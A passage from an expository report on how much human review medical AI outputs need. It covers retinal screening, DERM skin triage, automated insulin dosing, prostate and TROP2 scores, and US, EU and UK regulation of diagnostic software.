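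The two tests are less independent than they look, because endomysial antibodies bind to the same enzyme. A child who makes these antibodies without having the disease could test positive on both. The second sample protects mainly against other errors, such as a mislabelled tube or a faulty laboratory measurement. A second program that reads the same image offers less protection, because a mislabelled scan would affect both programs' results.

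The American College of Gastroenterology is more cautious about adults. Its 2023 guideline accepts the same two results as a likely diagnosis only in adults with symptoms who cannot or will not have an endoscopy, and otherwise still calls for a biopsy.

### What professional bodies ask for

Professional bodies differ on how much review AI needs, partly because they deal with different procedures. Requiring a person to examine every output is the easiest rule to understand and enforce. It matches present practice for heart tracings, where a doctor decides on each call-out, and it fits pancreatic surgery, where there is time for review. Cytologists such as Levy and Vaickus take this view of automated slide readings. But the rule does not specify when the person must look or require the review to achieve anything. In Houston, a check that stopped 3% of false call-outs would satisfy it. For tiny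 polyps, it would require pathologists to examine thousands of specimens to prevent very few cancers.

In its 2023 principles on AI, the American Medical Association instead calls for specified points at which a person intervenes, with a physician's judgement coming earlier in a patient's care as the potential for harm increases. This makes sense for pancreatic cysts. It gives less guidance on heart attacks, because both a needless procedure and a missed blockage can do irreversible harm, and an early review that slows treatment could do more harm than a later one carried out while the team prepares. The breast biopsy results show another difficulty with this approach, which is that review prevents little harm when errors are very rare, even if an error would lead to a large operation.

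The 2015 guideline from the College of American Pathologists and the Association of Directors of Anatomic and Surgical Pathology leaves more to local judgement. It recommends that laboratories review selected cases in time to affect the patient's care, but does not give one list of cases for all laboratories. The guideline was not written for AI, but a laboratory could use it to direct second opinions to the diagnoses where its own records show the most errors, and update the selection when it introduces new software.

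Both ESPGHAN's rule and the limit that genetics laboratories place on computer predictions rely on independent confirmation. Confirmation works well if a second test is quick, harmless and likely to fail for different reasons. The HPV test meets most of these conditions in cervical screening. For a suspected heart attack, doctors can measure troponin. In Houston, troponin ruled out a heart attack in the four false call-outs that cardiologists cancelled. But troponin can take hours to rise after an artery closes, so waiting for a clear result would seriously harm patients with a real blockage. For a biopsy, the most independent confirmation may be a review by another pathologist.

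Endoscopy societies come closest to accepting a decision that nobody else reviews. Once visual diagnosis meets the ESGE or ASGE accuracy thresholds, a doctor may leave certain tiny polyps in place, or remove and discard them, without a pathologist's review. The doctor still makes the decision, and the thresholds don't measure what happens to patients afterwards. Radiologists have asked for more evidence before software works alone. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without more rigorous testing and monitoring. AI has improved greatly since then, but newer programs need the same evidence.

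To show that review adds nothing, a trial has to compare the software alone with a doctor who uses it. Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for colonoscopy in *Comparing Endoscopist Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps Assisted by Artificial Intelligence (CADX)*. They randomly assigned patients to have their polyps classified by the program alone or by an endoscopist who had seen the program's answer. None of the heart-tracing studies made this comparison. In ARISE, a doctor received every alarm, so the trial supports using AI to speed up doctors, not to replace them.

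A trial also needs enough cases for the risk involved. In the illustration with a short delay, review stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 5% of recommendations are wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that a program's error rate is below that threshold would take about 65 recommendations if it made no mistakes, and several hundred if it made a few. An endoscopy unit can collect that many polyps fairly quickly, but a pancreatic surgery unit might take years to collect enough cases. Its surgeons would also have to operate on the program's recommendation alone to find out how often it was wrong.

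## Where AI outputs guide treatment without case-by-case review

Some AI outputs already affect treatment without a clinician checking each one. In some cases a regulator or health service trusts the device enough to allow this, as with programs that screen the eyes of people with diabetes. In others, a clinician can't check the output by looking at the slide, because the program computes a score from patterns that no pathologist can see. The doctor still chooses the treatment but has to take the score on trust.

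### The AMA's three classes of software

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes US doctors use for billing. *CPT Appendix S* sorts AI services into three classes by what the software produces. The panel in charge of the codes revised the class definitions in May 2026.

| Class | What the software produces | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
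| Assistive | Relevant data, but no score, category or conclusion | Interprets the data and writes a report |
| Augmentative | A new score, index or category that is more than a sum or average of the inputs, but no conclusion | Usually uses it as part of other work, such as planning an operation |
| Autonomous | A score or category plus a diagnosis or a specific recommendation | Depends on the level |

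Autonomous software has three levels:

1. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician accepts or rejects it.
2. At Level II, the software will act unless someone stops it in time, for example after an alert.
3. At Level III, the software acts and continues until a clinician intervenes. The clinician reviews how treatment is going over many actions instead of approving each one.

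The previous version of the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) gives retinal imaging as its example of an autonomous service. Automated insulin dosing fits Level III best, although the definition doesn't mention patients, who are usually the ones who intervene.

Critics object that the AMA describes the classes in prose but gives no rules for choosing between them. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026), a blog post written mostly by ChatGPT and Claude, points out that assistive software may report a "risk for" a disease, while augmentative software may report a "risk score". A program that computes a 30% risk of heart failure could fit either class. The post also notes that applicants must consult the appendix if their service uses AI, but the AMA doesn't define AI. The post isn't an authoritative source, but the AMA's text supports both objections. The appendix's 2025 version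 also gave a "likelihood" of disease as an example of an autonomous conclusion, while the 2026 version lists "likelihood of" among the terms that assistive software may use.

Discoveries in Health Policy's *AMA's Appendix S* (2026), a later post announcing a white paper, argues that the classes fail because they mix several questions. It proposes three numbered classes with mutually exclusive rules, and would record separately how much control people have. The AMA defends its classes mostly on practical grounds. Its *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* explains that the panel revised the taxonomy in response to requests for clearer boundaries, and has accepted 43 codes classified this way. Those decisions don't show whether a second panel would classify the same services the same way.

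The classes also don't rank outputs by their influence on treatment. A score that determines whether a man with prostate cancer gets hormone therapy would probably be classed as augmentative, one class below software that only refers people to an eye clinic.

### Retinal screening that refers patients

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices. In primary care, staff photograph the retina and a program determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, the FDA has cleared three such systems. The first, now called LumineticsCore, received clearance in 2018 after a trial with 900 primary care patients, in which it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

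If 100 of 1,000 patients have disease that needs referral, then at those rates the program refers 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers 84 people who don't need it. The specialist examines each referred patient before any injection or laser treatment, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. For the 13 missed patients, the next chance of detection is their next screening.

EyeArt, another of the three systems, balances sensitivity and specificity differently. In a pooled analysis of 17 studies reported by Glance (2025), its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity was 81%. Among the same 1,000 patients, it would miss 5 and wrongly refer 171. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) covers a programme in which 93.6% of screenings succeeded and 27.2% of patients got a referral. Few American clinics use such systems, however. Glance cites claims data in which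 doctors billed the code for automated retinal analysis only 3,440 times, compared with 154,136 times for diabetic eye imaging.

England has been more cautious and still has people grade every diabetic eye screening image. A second person checks the abnormal ones and a random 10% of the normal ones. In 2024 the UK National Screening Committee received a proposal to replace the first grader with software. People would still grade the images the software flagged, those it couldn't read, and a random 10% of those it cleared. The committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review, confirms that the committee does not currently recommend automated grading. In the one English study with detailed results, three programs found disease needing referral about as well as human graders, across ages and ethnic groups, but raised more false alarms. The reviewers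 found no British evidence on value for money and suggested testing the better programs in the health service.

Scotland already uses a program as its first grader, and a person sees only the images it classes as abnormal or unreadable. Some of the difference between countries may come from what patients would get without AI. An American patient who gets no automated test may get no eye examination, whereas in England the software would replace a trained grader.

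### Skin software that discharges patients

A British program called DERM can end a patient's urgent referral without a doctor seeing the case. Someone photographs the suspicious patch of skin using a smartphone with a magnifying attachment, and the program suggests a diagnosis. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, if DERM labels the lesion benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to watch for changes. If DERM suspects cancer or precancer, a dermatologist reviews the case and decides what to do, including whether to order a biopsy.

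About 650,000 people entered this pathway in England in 2023/24, and 120,000 did not have cancer confirmed or ruled out within the 28-day standard. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which technologies to use. Its *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* puts the share of people on the pathway with confirmed cancer at 6%.

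NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases, or 195,000 people a year at that volume. *DERM makes medical history*, an announcement by the manufacturer, Skin Analytics, claims 99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer. If this means that 998 of every 1,000 people DERM clears have no cancer, about 390 of those discharged each year would have cancer. Dermatologists would miss some of these cancers too, since NICE found signs that DERM is about as accurate as they are. But a patient who has just been given the all-clear may wait longer before seeking help again.

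NICE's committee first wanted more research, then decided to allow DERM for three years while the company collects evidence. The guidance requires regular monitoring and review by a professional for people with black or brown skin. NHS England says new sites should consider having a person check DERM's results until local staff are confident in how it works. In its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), NICE asks for data on accuracy, biopsies, appointments and disagreements with doctors. NICE checks progress every year and may withdraw the guidance if the evidence is late or unlikely to answer its questions. NICE's March 2026 update left the recommendations unchanged.

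Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, disputes the need for the extra review, though it offers the review in line with the guidance. It argues that DERM is approved to discharge patients of every skin type on its own. The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* states that there is no evidence that DERM does worse on darker skin, only less data, because 0.5% of British skin cancers occur in Black and Asian patients. Even if DERM missed none, showing with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of cancers in this group would take about 60 cases. Finding 60 such cases would require about 12,000 skin cancers across all patients, roughly the number found in 200,000 urgent referrals. Review by a person is a sensible precaution in the meantime, and it affects few patients.

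### Insulin pumps that set doses

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all day, and too much can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. No clinician could approve a new dose every five minutes, so safety depends on the accuracy of the sensor and on limits built into the system.

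The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) states how accurate the sensor must be. The manufacturer compares the sensor's readings with laboratory blood tests in a clinical study.

| Sensor reading | Close to the blood value | Not wildly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL (low) | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70–180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
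| Above 180 mg/dL (high) | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |

Over the whole range, more than 87% of the glucose sensor's readings must be within 20% of the blood value. The 87% is a lower 95% confidence bound, so the share observed in the study has to be somewhat higher. The sensor may never read below 70 mg/dL when the blood value is above 180 mg/dL, or above 180 when it is below 70. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is actually falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in reverse.

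A sensor that only just meets these conditions can still be badly wrong in 1% of readings, or about three a day at one reading every five minutes. The dose limits matter because of such errors. Tandem Diabetes Care's *FDA Announces Clearance of Control-IQ as First in New Category* describes the limits in one widely used system, which predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. The system stops background insulin if it predicts a value below 70. If it predicts a value above 180, it calculates the extra dose that would bring glucose down to 110, but gives only 60% of it. diaTribe's *Tandem’s Control-IQ Cleared in United States* confirms that the system gives this extra dose at most once an hour, and adds that users still have to request insulin for meals.

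Suppose that one unit of insulin lowers a woman's glucose by 40 mg/dL, ignoring any insulin already at work in her body. Her glucose is steady at 150, but a 40% sensor error makes the system predict 210. The full dose of 2.5 units would take her down to 50, which is dangerously low. The 60% limit reduces the dose to 1.5 units, which takes her to 90, a safe level. This limit works like the cap on predictions in genetics, except that it restricts the dose rather than the weight given to the reading.

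Too little insulin is also harmful. An older system, Basal-IQ, could only pause insulin delivery. It resumed delivery after 120 minutes of suspension within any 150-minute period, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*.

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data, a log of every command and alarm, and proof that treatment stays safe when the devices lose contact. The FDA does not set a maximum dose for these programs. They may normally take readings only from sensors cleared under the rule above. Clearance isn't always enough, because the FDA has a separate category under the same rule for sensors that patients may use to choose their own doses but that may not supply readings to an automated system.

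FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes limits on the dosing program in Omnipod 5, an insulin pump worn on the skin. If the program receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it gives no more than the background dose that the user or doctor set in advance. The summary warns against use in children under six, pregnant women, people on dialysis and anyone who needs less than six units of insulin a day. It also warns against use by people taking hydroxyurea, because the drug makes the sensor read too high and the pump would then give too much insulin.

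The main trial followed 240 people for 13 weeks. Time in the target range of 70–180 mg/dL rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children and from 64.7% to 73.9% in older participants. Three people had severe low blood sugar, which the investigators did not attribute to the device, and one had ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. The trial compared these results with two weeks of each person's usual treatment, not with a control group. It also covered only 60 person-years, so a harm affecting one user in 200 each year would probably not have appeared.

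Monitoring after approval has to find such harms. Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology*, a copy of FDA data, records that the agency required a larger follow-up study when it extended that system to children aged 6 to 13. The FDA has continued to clear these programs, and Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* records a clearance in April 2026. Some programs now automate more of the dosing. Innolitics' *iLet® Dosing Decision Software* describes one that sets all background doses itself and accepts finger-prick results for a limited time if the sensor fails.

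### Prostate scores that a pathologist can't check

Men with prostate cancer often have radiotherapy, and some also take drugs that block testosterone. These drugs can prevent the cancer from spreading but cause hot flushes, bone loss and sexual problems. The American company Artera sells a test that predicts whether a man will benefit from the drugs, using a neural network that combines images of his biopsy slide with details such as his age. A pathologist who doubts DERM's reading of a biopsied lesion can examine the tissue, but nobody can check Artera's prediction that way because no visible feature on the slide shows whether the man will benefit.

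Evidence from randomised trials has to replace case-by-case review. Researchers finalise the program, then run it on stored slides that were not used for training. The slides come from a completed trial that randomly assigned men to receive hormone therapy or not and recorded their outcomes. If the therapy helped men with a positive score much more than men with a negative one, the score can guide treatment. It isn't enough for the score to predict who will do badly, because men with a worse outlook may not benefit more from the therapy.

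Daniel Spratt and colleagues published the main test of this kind in 2023. They used slides from 1,594 men who had joined a trial between 1994 and 2001 and had radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Among the 543 men with a positive score, hormone therapy cut the risk of distant spread by 66% (confidence interval 37% to 81%). Among the 1,051 with a negative score, the risk was 8% lower with hormone therapy, a difference that could be due to chance.

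The negative result is the one that changes treatment, because it suggests that two-thirds of the men could skip hormone therapy. But its confidence interval runs from a 41% reduction to a 43% increase, so the therapy could still have a useful benefit. Radiotherapy doses were also lower in the 1990s than now, which may affect how much benefit hormone therapy adds.

In 2025 researchers reported a similar analysis for abiraterone, a stronger hormone drug, in 1,336 men with high-risk cancer that had not spread. In the quarter of men with a positive score, abiraterone lowered the five-year risk of death from 17% to 9%. In the others, the risk fell from 7% to 4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On these rounded figures, the risk fell by nearly half in both groups. The score may therefore mostly identify men at higher risk. These men have more to gain from any effective drug,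 which can still be a good reason to treat them first.

The FDA authorised Artera's software in 2025 to estimate the long-term risk of spread and death in men whose prostate cancer has not spread. Estimating risk is a narrower claim than predicting who benefits from hormone therapy. The prostate guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, includes the test as an option.

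A doctor can still check that the slide belongs to the right patient and contains enough tumour, and that the patient resembles the men in the trials. But a man who skips hormone therapy and later has a recurrence might have had one even with it, so the doctor can't tell even from the outcome whether his score was wrong.

### A computed test for a cancer drug

A companion diagnostic is a test that doctors use to decide whether a patient should get a particular drug. Pathologists usually read such tests by eye, for example by judging how strongly a stain colours the tumour cells. Reading by eye did not work well for datopotamab deruxtecan, a lung cancer drug that attaches to the protein TROP2 and carries a poison into the cell.

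AstraZeneca, one of the drug's developers, therefore built a program that measures the stain in each tumour cell's outer membrane and interior, then calculates the membrane's share. A lower share means that relatively more of the protein is inside the cell. The tumour counts as positive if the share is low enough in at least 75% of its cells. A pathologist can see whether the stain worked, but can't make thousands of such measurements by eye.

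The program's developers tested it on stored samples from a randomised trial that compared the drug with docetaxel, a standard chemotherapy. Samples were available from 352 of the 604 patients. Among patients with positive tumours, the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 6.9 months with the new drug and 4.1 months with docetaxel. Among those with negative tumours, it was 2.9 months with the new drug and 4.0 months with docetaxel. A false positive could therefore lead to a patient being given a drug that works no better than docetaxel, and perhaps worse.

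These results came from a retrospective analysis, and two in five patients had no usable sample. In April 2025 the FDA granted Roche's version of the test breakthrough status, which speeds up review but is not an approval. Two months later, the agency approved the drug for one group of lung cancer patients without requiring the test. Trials that select patients by their score in advance will provide much stronger evidence.

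### What each system had to prove

| | Main evidence | Limits on use | Monitoring | If the software can't give a sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal screening | Accuracy against human graders or a reference standard | Detects diabetic eye disease only | In the English proposal, people grade 10% of cleared images | A person grades the images |
| DERM | Accuracy compared with dermatologists | Adults already referred for suspected cancer | Three years of data, with yearly checks by NICE | A dermatologist assesses the lesion |
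| Insulin dosing | Sensor accuracy and a clinical trial | Excludes groups such as pregnant women | Event logs, and follow-up studies if the FDA requires them | The pump gives a preset dose |
| Prostate score | Stored slides from randomised trials | Cancer that has not spread | Results take years to appear | Doctors use the usual risk groups |
| TROP2 score | Stored samples from one randomised trial | Still under study | Trials that select patients by score | Doctors choose without the score |

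In this table, the devices that act alone have less evidence from randomised trials than the scores that a doctor interprets. This is understandable, because a blood test can show within minutes that a glucose reading was wrong, and an eye specialist can confirm or reject a referral. But only a comparison between randomly assigned groups can show whether the prostate and TROP2 scores lead to better treatment.

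### Can any system start an irreversible procedure?

The retinal programs refer patients to specialists, DERM discharges patients whose skin lesions it classes as benign, and the insulin programs set doses and can adjust them a few minutes later. Only a doctor can decide on an eye injection, skin biopsy or cancer drug.

The closest exception is the implanted defibrillator, which is much older than modern AI. It monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers an electric shock without waiting for a clinician's review. A surgeon has already decided to implant it, but the shock can't be undone, and some shocks are unnecessary. Waiting for review would usually be fatal, so delay does more harm than a false alarm. Few biopsies or planned operations are that urgent.

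The harm from a mistaken all-clear can't always be undone. A melanoma that DERM clears may have spread by the time the patient returns, and so may a breast cancer on a mammogram that software files as low risk. Insulin can't be taken back once a pump has delivered it, though sugar can counteract it. Regulators seem to have granted autonomy where each action is small or where a later check has a good chance of catching the error, but that check is weakest for patients who receive an all-clear.

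### Trial populations, drift and responsibility

Trials often leave out people who will later use the device. In the Omnipod 5 trial, 98% of the children and 92% of the older participants were white, and nearly all had used a glucose sensor before. Label exclusions and follow-up studies help with known gaps in the evidence, such as pregnancy. But the warnings in the FDA's summary don't cover people who have never used a sensor, so their doctors have to rely on training and early follow-up.

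A device can also spread beyond the setting where researchers tested it. HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026) reports that Skin Analytics has launched a version of DERM for ordinary smartphones, for use in places such as pharmacies. NICE assessed DERM only in patients whom a doctor had already referred. Cancers would probably be rarer in a pharmacy and the photographs more varied, so the figures from referred patients for missed cancers and for the share of flagged lesions that are cancer would not apply there.

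A device's accuracy can change over time even if it stays in one place. DERM's algorithm is fixed, but a new camera or a different mix of patients can still affect its accuracy. Someone whose insulin dose depends on a sensor can check it against a finger-prick test the same day. A laboratory that runs prostate scores could rescan a set of reference slides every month, much as it runs control samples through a blood analyser. Rescanning would reveal a change in the scanner long before any change in survival, but it wouldn't show whether the score still predicts benefit under newer treatments.

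Responsibility is hardest to assign when no clinician has seen the case. Richard Frank, who helped write the AMA's classes, told the AMA that autonomous devices will remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". That reasonably describes Level I, where a physician accepts or rejects each recommendation, but not a patient whom DERM discharges, because no physician judged that lesion. The FDA's insulin rule is more practical. It requires a plan that divides responsibility for complaints, investigations and reports of harm among the makers of the sensor, program and pump, and the event log lets them trace which device failed. NICE makes Skin Analytics responsible for collecting the evidence on DERM, but each hospital still has to decide who contacts a patient when a later diagnosis shows that the all-clear was wrong.

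## What law and regulation require

Regulators decide how strictly to control diagnostic software based largely on how its manufacturer intends it to be used. A common starting point is *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators. The framework sorts software by the role of its output and the seriousness of the patient's condition.

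Software informs care if its output won't trigger immediate or near-term action, for example when it lists treatment options. It drives care if its output guides the next test or treatment, as in triage. It treats or diagnoses if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. Category IV software has the greatest potential impact on patients.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
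|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that maps a skin lesion to diagnose it as malignant or benign is in category IV. Software that tracks a lesion's growth to supplement a clinician's other information is in category III. The disease is the same, but the second program is meant to contribute to the clinician's judgement, not replace it. That distinction depends on the manufacturer's description of the software, but automation bias can lead clinicians to treat the second program's output as a diagnosis.

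Software that guides biopsies is hard to classify under the IMDRF framework. IMDRF cites avoiding an unnecessary biopsy as one reason to call a situation "serious", but a life-threatening disease such as cancer makes it "critical". A program that helps radiologists choose whom to biopsy could therefore be in category II or III. Each program also keeps its own category when it supplies its output to another, so the categories do not reflect the risk that the two count the same finding twice.

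IMDRF's supplement, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), asks manufacturers to describe how independently their software acts. It calls software "conditionally autonomous" if, for example, it files normal findings on its own but sends abnormal ones to a clinician. The supplement does not change the four categories, and neither document is law.

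US regulators are considering a similar combination for generative AI devices. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that would set requirements by both clinical significance and autonomy, according to the law firm Katten (2026). The paper proposes no change in policy, and comments are open until 19 October, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

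### The US exemption for decision support

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
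4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, is nonbinding guidance on how the agency interprets these criteria, which are set by law.

The first criterion keeps most programs that read scans, slides and heart tracings under device rules, even if a doctor checks every output. The same applies to software that analyses genetic sequences, including when the input is a file listing a patient's variants. A stream of readings from a glucose sensor counts as a pattern, unlike a single blood glucose result, which counts as medical information.

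The FDA treats a radiology report stating that a BI-RADS category 4 lesion is present as medical information, which exempt software may use. It also accepts a summary of the output of legally marketed detection software, such as the number of marks on an image. A program may therefore use a mammogram report without FDA authorisation, even though the software that read the mammogram may need it. FDA guidance doesn't require the report to state whether software prompted the radiologist's finding, so the exemption doesn't prevent linked systems from losing track of where a finding came from.

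For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the method in plain language, the data behind it and the validation results, and tell users what patient information is missing. In one FDA example, a program uses a mammogram report and other records to suggest follow-up. It is still a device because users can't see which inputs it considered or which mattered most, even though it isn't time-critical and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases.

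### One recommendation, with time to check it

Software that gives a specific diagnostic or treatment directive fails the third criterion. However, the FDA says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the program also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would regulate it.

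Time-critical software still counts as a medical device because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The FDA may choose not to enforce its device requirements for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the program predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Sepsis alarms also remain devices, even if they use only information from the patient's record.

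The guidance also treats chronic and acute back pain differently. Software may recommend a single pathway for a patient with chronic low back pain, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spinal surgeon. It must base the recommendation on the patient's history, the duration of symptoms and documented findings, and the recommendation must be intended for a professional to review. Software that recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury stays under FDA oversight, because the patient may need immediate treatment.

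The pathways differ in how much time the clinician has rather than in how invasive the treatment is, since either could end in an operation. This distinction partly fits the comparison of review with delay, because checking a referral for chronic pain does the patient little harm. But it relies on clinicians catching the software's errors when they have enough time and information. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from biased predictions.

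Evidence that haste worsens automation bias is also limited. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the FDA for supporting this concern with only a 2004 aeronautics paper. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown didn't make participants give up correct judgements more often. There is still good reason to treat urgent software differently, because clinicians have less chance to look for other evidence or correct a mistake.

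### What changed from 2022

The 2022 guidance treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device and stated that a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion. The new version drops both statements and lists several risk scores as examples of software that the FDA won't regulate for now. It also accepts some medical information that clinicians would not commonly discuss with each other or with patients, if well-accepted sources support its relevance.

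Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Cooley calls the two changes to the third criterion significant but says the guidance as a whole isn't a fundamental change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) describes major changes to that criterion and suggests that the FDA may have needed to ask for public comment first. It also offers the opposite reading, that skipping public comment implies the policy didn't change much.

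Cooley says that software that gives only one recommendation can now count as exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) disagree in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, arguing that such software still fails the third criterion and that the FDA is merely choosing not to act. The guidance supports their reading because it describes the policy as enforcement discretion, which the FDA could end without Congress changing the law. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome some loosening but warn that poorly validated risk scores could harm patients.

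The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion, along with most of its discussion of time-critical decisions. Arnold & Porter incorrectly report that the agency removed the discussion of automation bias. The reissue on 29 January deleted references to time-critical decisions that the agency had left under the third criterion by mistake.

Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates For Digital Health And Wellness* reports that in January the FDA also withdrew its guidance adopting the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's (IMDRF) principles for the clinical evaluation of software. The decision-support guidance still refers readers to IMDRF's categories but doesn't use them to decide which software is exempt.

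### What the approved use allows

A manufacturer's statement of intended use describes what a device is designed to do, which patients it is for and who should use it. IMDRF recommends that the statement include the disease, setting, inputs, outputs and the device's place in the patient's care, and notes that identical software with a different context of use is a different device. The evidence that supported the approval may not apply outside that context.

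In September 2026 the FDA published an order on software that uses machine learning to notify clinicians of a possible heart condition. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* that such software may suggest that a patient needs referral or further tests, but is not intended to give diagnostic-quality output. The first device in this class looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle.

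Suppose 1 in 500 people has the condition and a program detects it with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity (the accuracy figures are illustrative). Among 100,000 people, it flags 140 with the condition and 998 without it, so a flagged person has about a 12% chance of having it. A 12% chance can justify an ultrasound scan of the heart but not surgery to thin the heart muscle. The intended use therefore limits what the alert can lead to, as long as clinicians respect it.

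US law doesn't generally require doctors to use a diagnostic device only for its authorised purposes. Federal law stops the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's decision to use a legally marketed device for another purpose in treating a patient. The restrictions fall mainly on the manufacturer, which can't promote uses that the FDA hasn't authorised. If a doctor operated on the basis of an AI tool's heart alert alone, the FDA would not normally penalise the doctor, but a patient who sued could cite the tool's label as evidence that the decision was unreasonable.

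Using a device's results beyond its approved use can also affect whether other software is exempt from regulation. The FDA generally treats a device's results as medical information when users follow its required labelling. A company can't safely assume that its decision-support program is exempt if the program uses a device's notification as a confirmed diagnosis.

### European device classes and human oversight

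The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software by the consequences of the decisions it informs. Such software is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that could lead to a needless operation therefore needs closer scrutiny before sale, but the classification does not require anyone to review each output.

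Software that examines blood, tissue or genes usually falls under a separate regulation for laboratory tests, which ranks products by risk from class A to class D. Cancer tests and companion diagnostics are normally in class C, the second highest. In both systems, an independent body assesses higher-risk products, which must also meet rules on clinical evidence and monitoring.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical AI that needs an outside assessment. Developers must design the software so that people can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must follow the software's instructions. A hospital that changes the software's intended purpose can take on the duties of a manufacturer, so going beyond the approved use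 carries a more direct legal risk than in the United States.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply in August 2027, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most of its requirements for high-risk AI would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission would bring such requirements into device law through later measures. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal.

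Even after 2028, oversight won't necessarily mean examining each case. A hospital could audit a sample of the mammograms its software clears and stop using the software if its results changed. The AI Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately verify the identification before anyone acts on it. EU legislators chose not to write an equivalent rule for biopsies or operations.

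### Decisions made only by a computer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, but when the decision uses health data, they normally require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The patient must also have safeguards, usually including the right to ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

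Discharging a patient from a cancer pathway without a clinician looking at the case could well count as such a decision, but a recommendation that a surgeon properly considers would not. The rule still applies if someone approves every output without thought, because the person involved must have a real influence on the result.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the GDPR's rule on automated decisions harder to avoid in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It decided that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a laboratory's AI score might count as the decision if surgeons almost always followed it, but a court could decide a medical case differently because of its facts. The GDPR would also help many patients only after a decision, when they ask for a person to review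 it.

### The current UK position

The UK has no general AI act. Great Britain still regulates medical devices mainly under 2002 rules based on older EU law. These rules allow some diagnostic software into the lowest risk class without an outside assessment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to make the classification stricter. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

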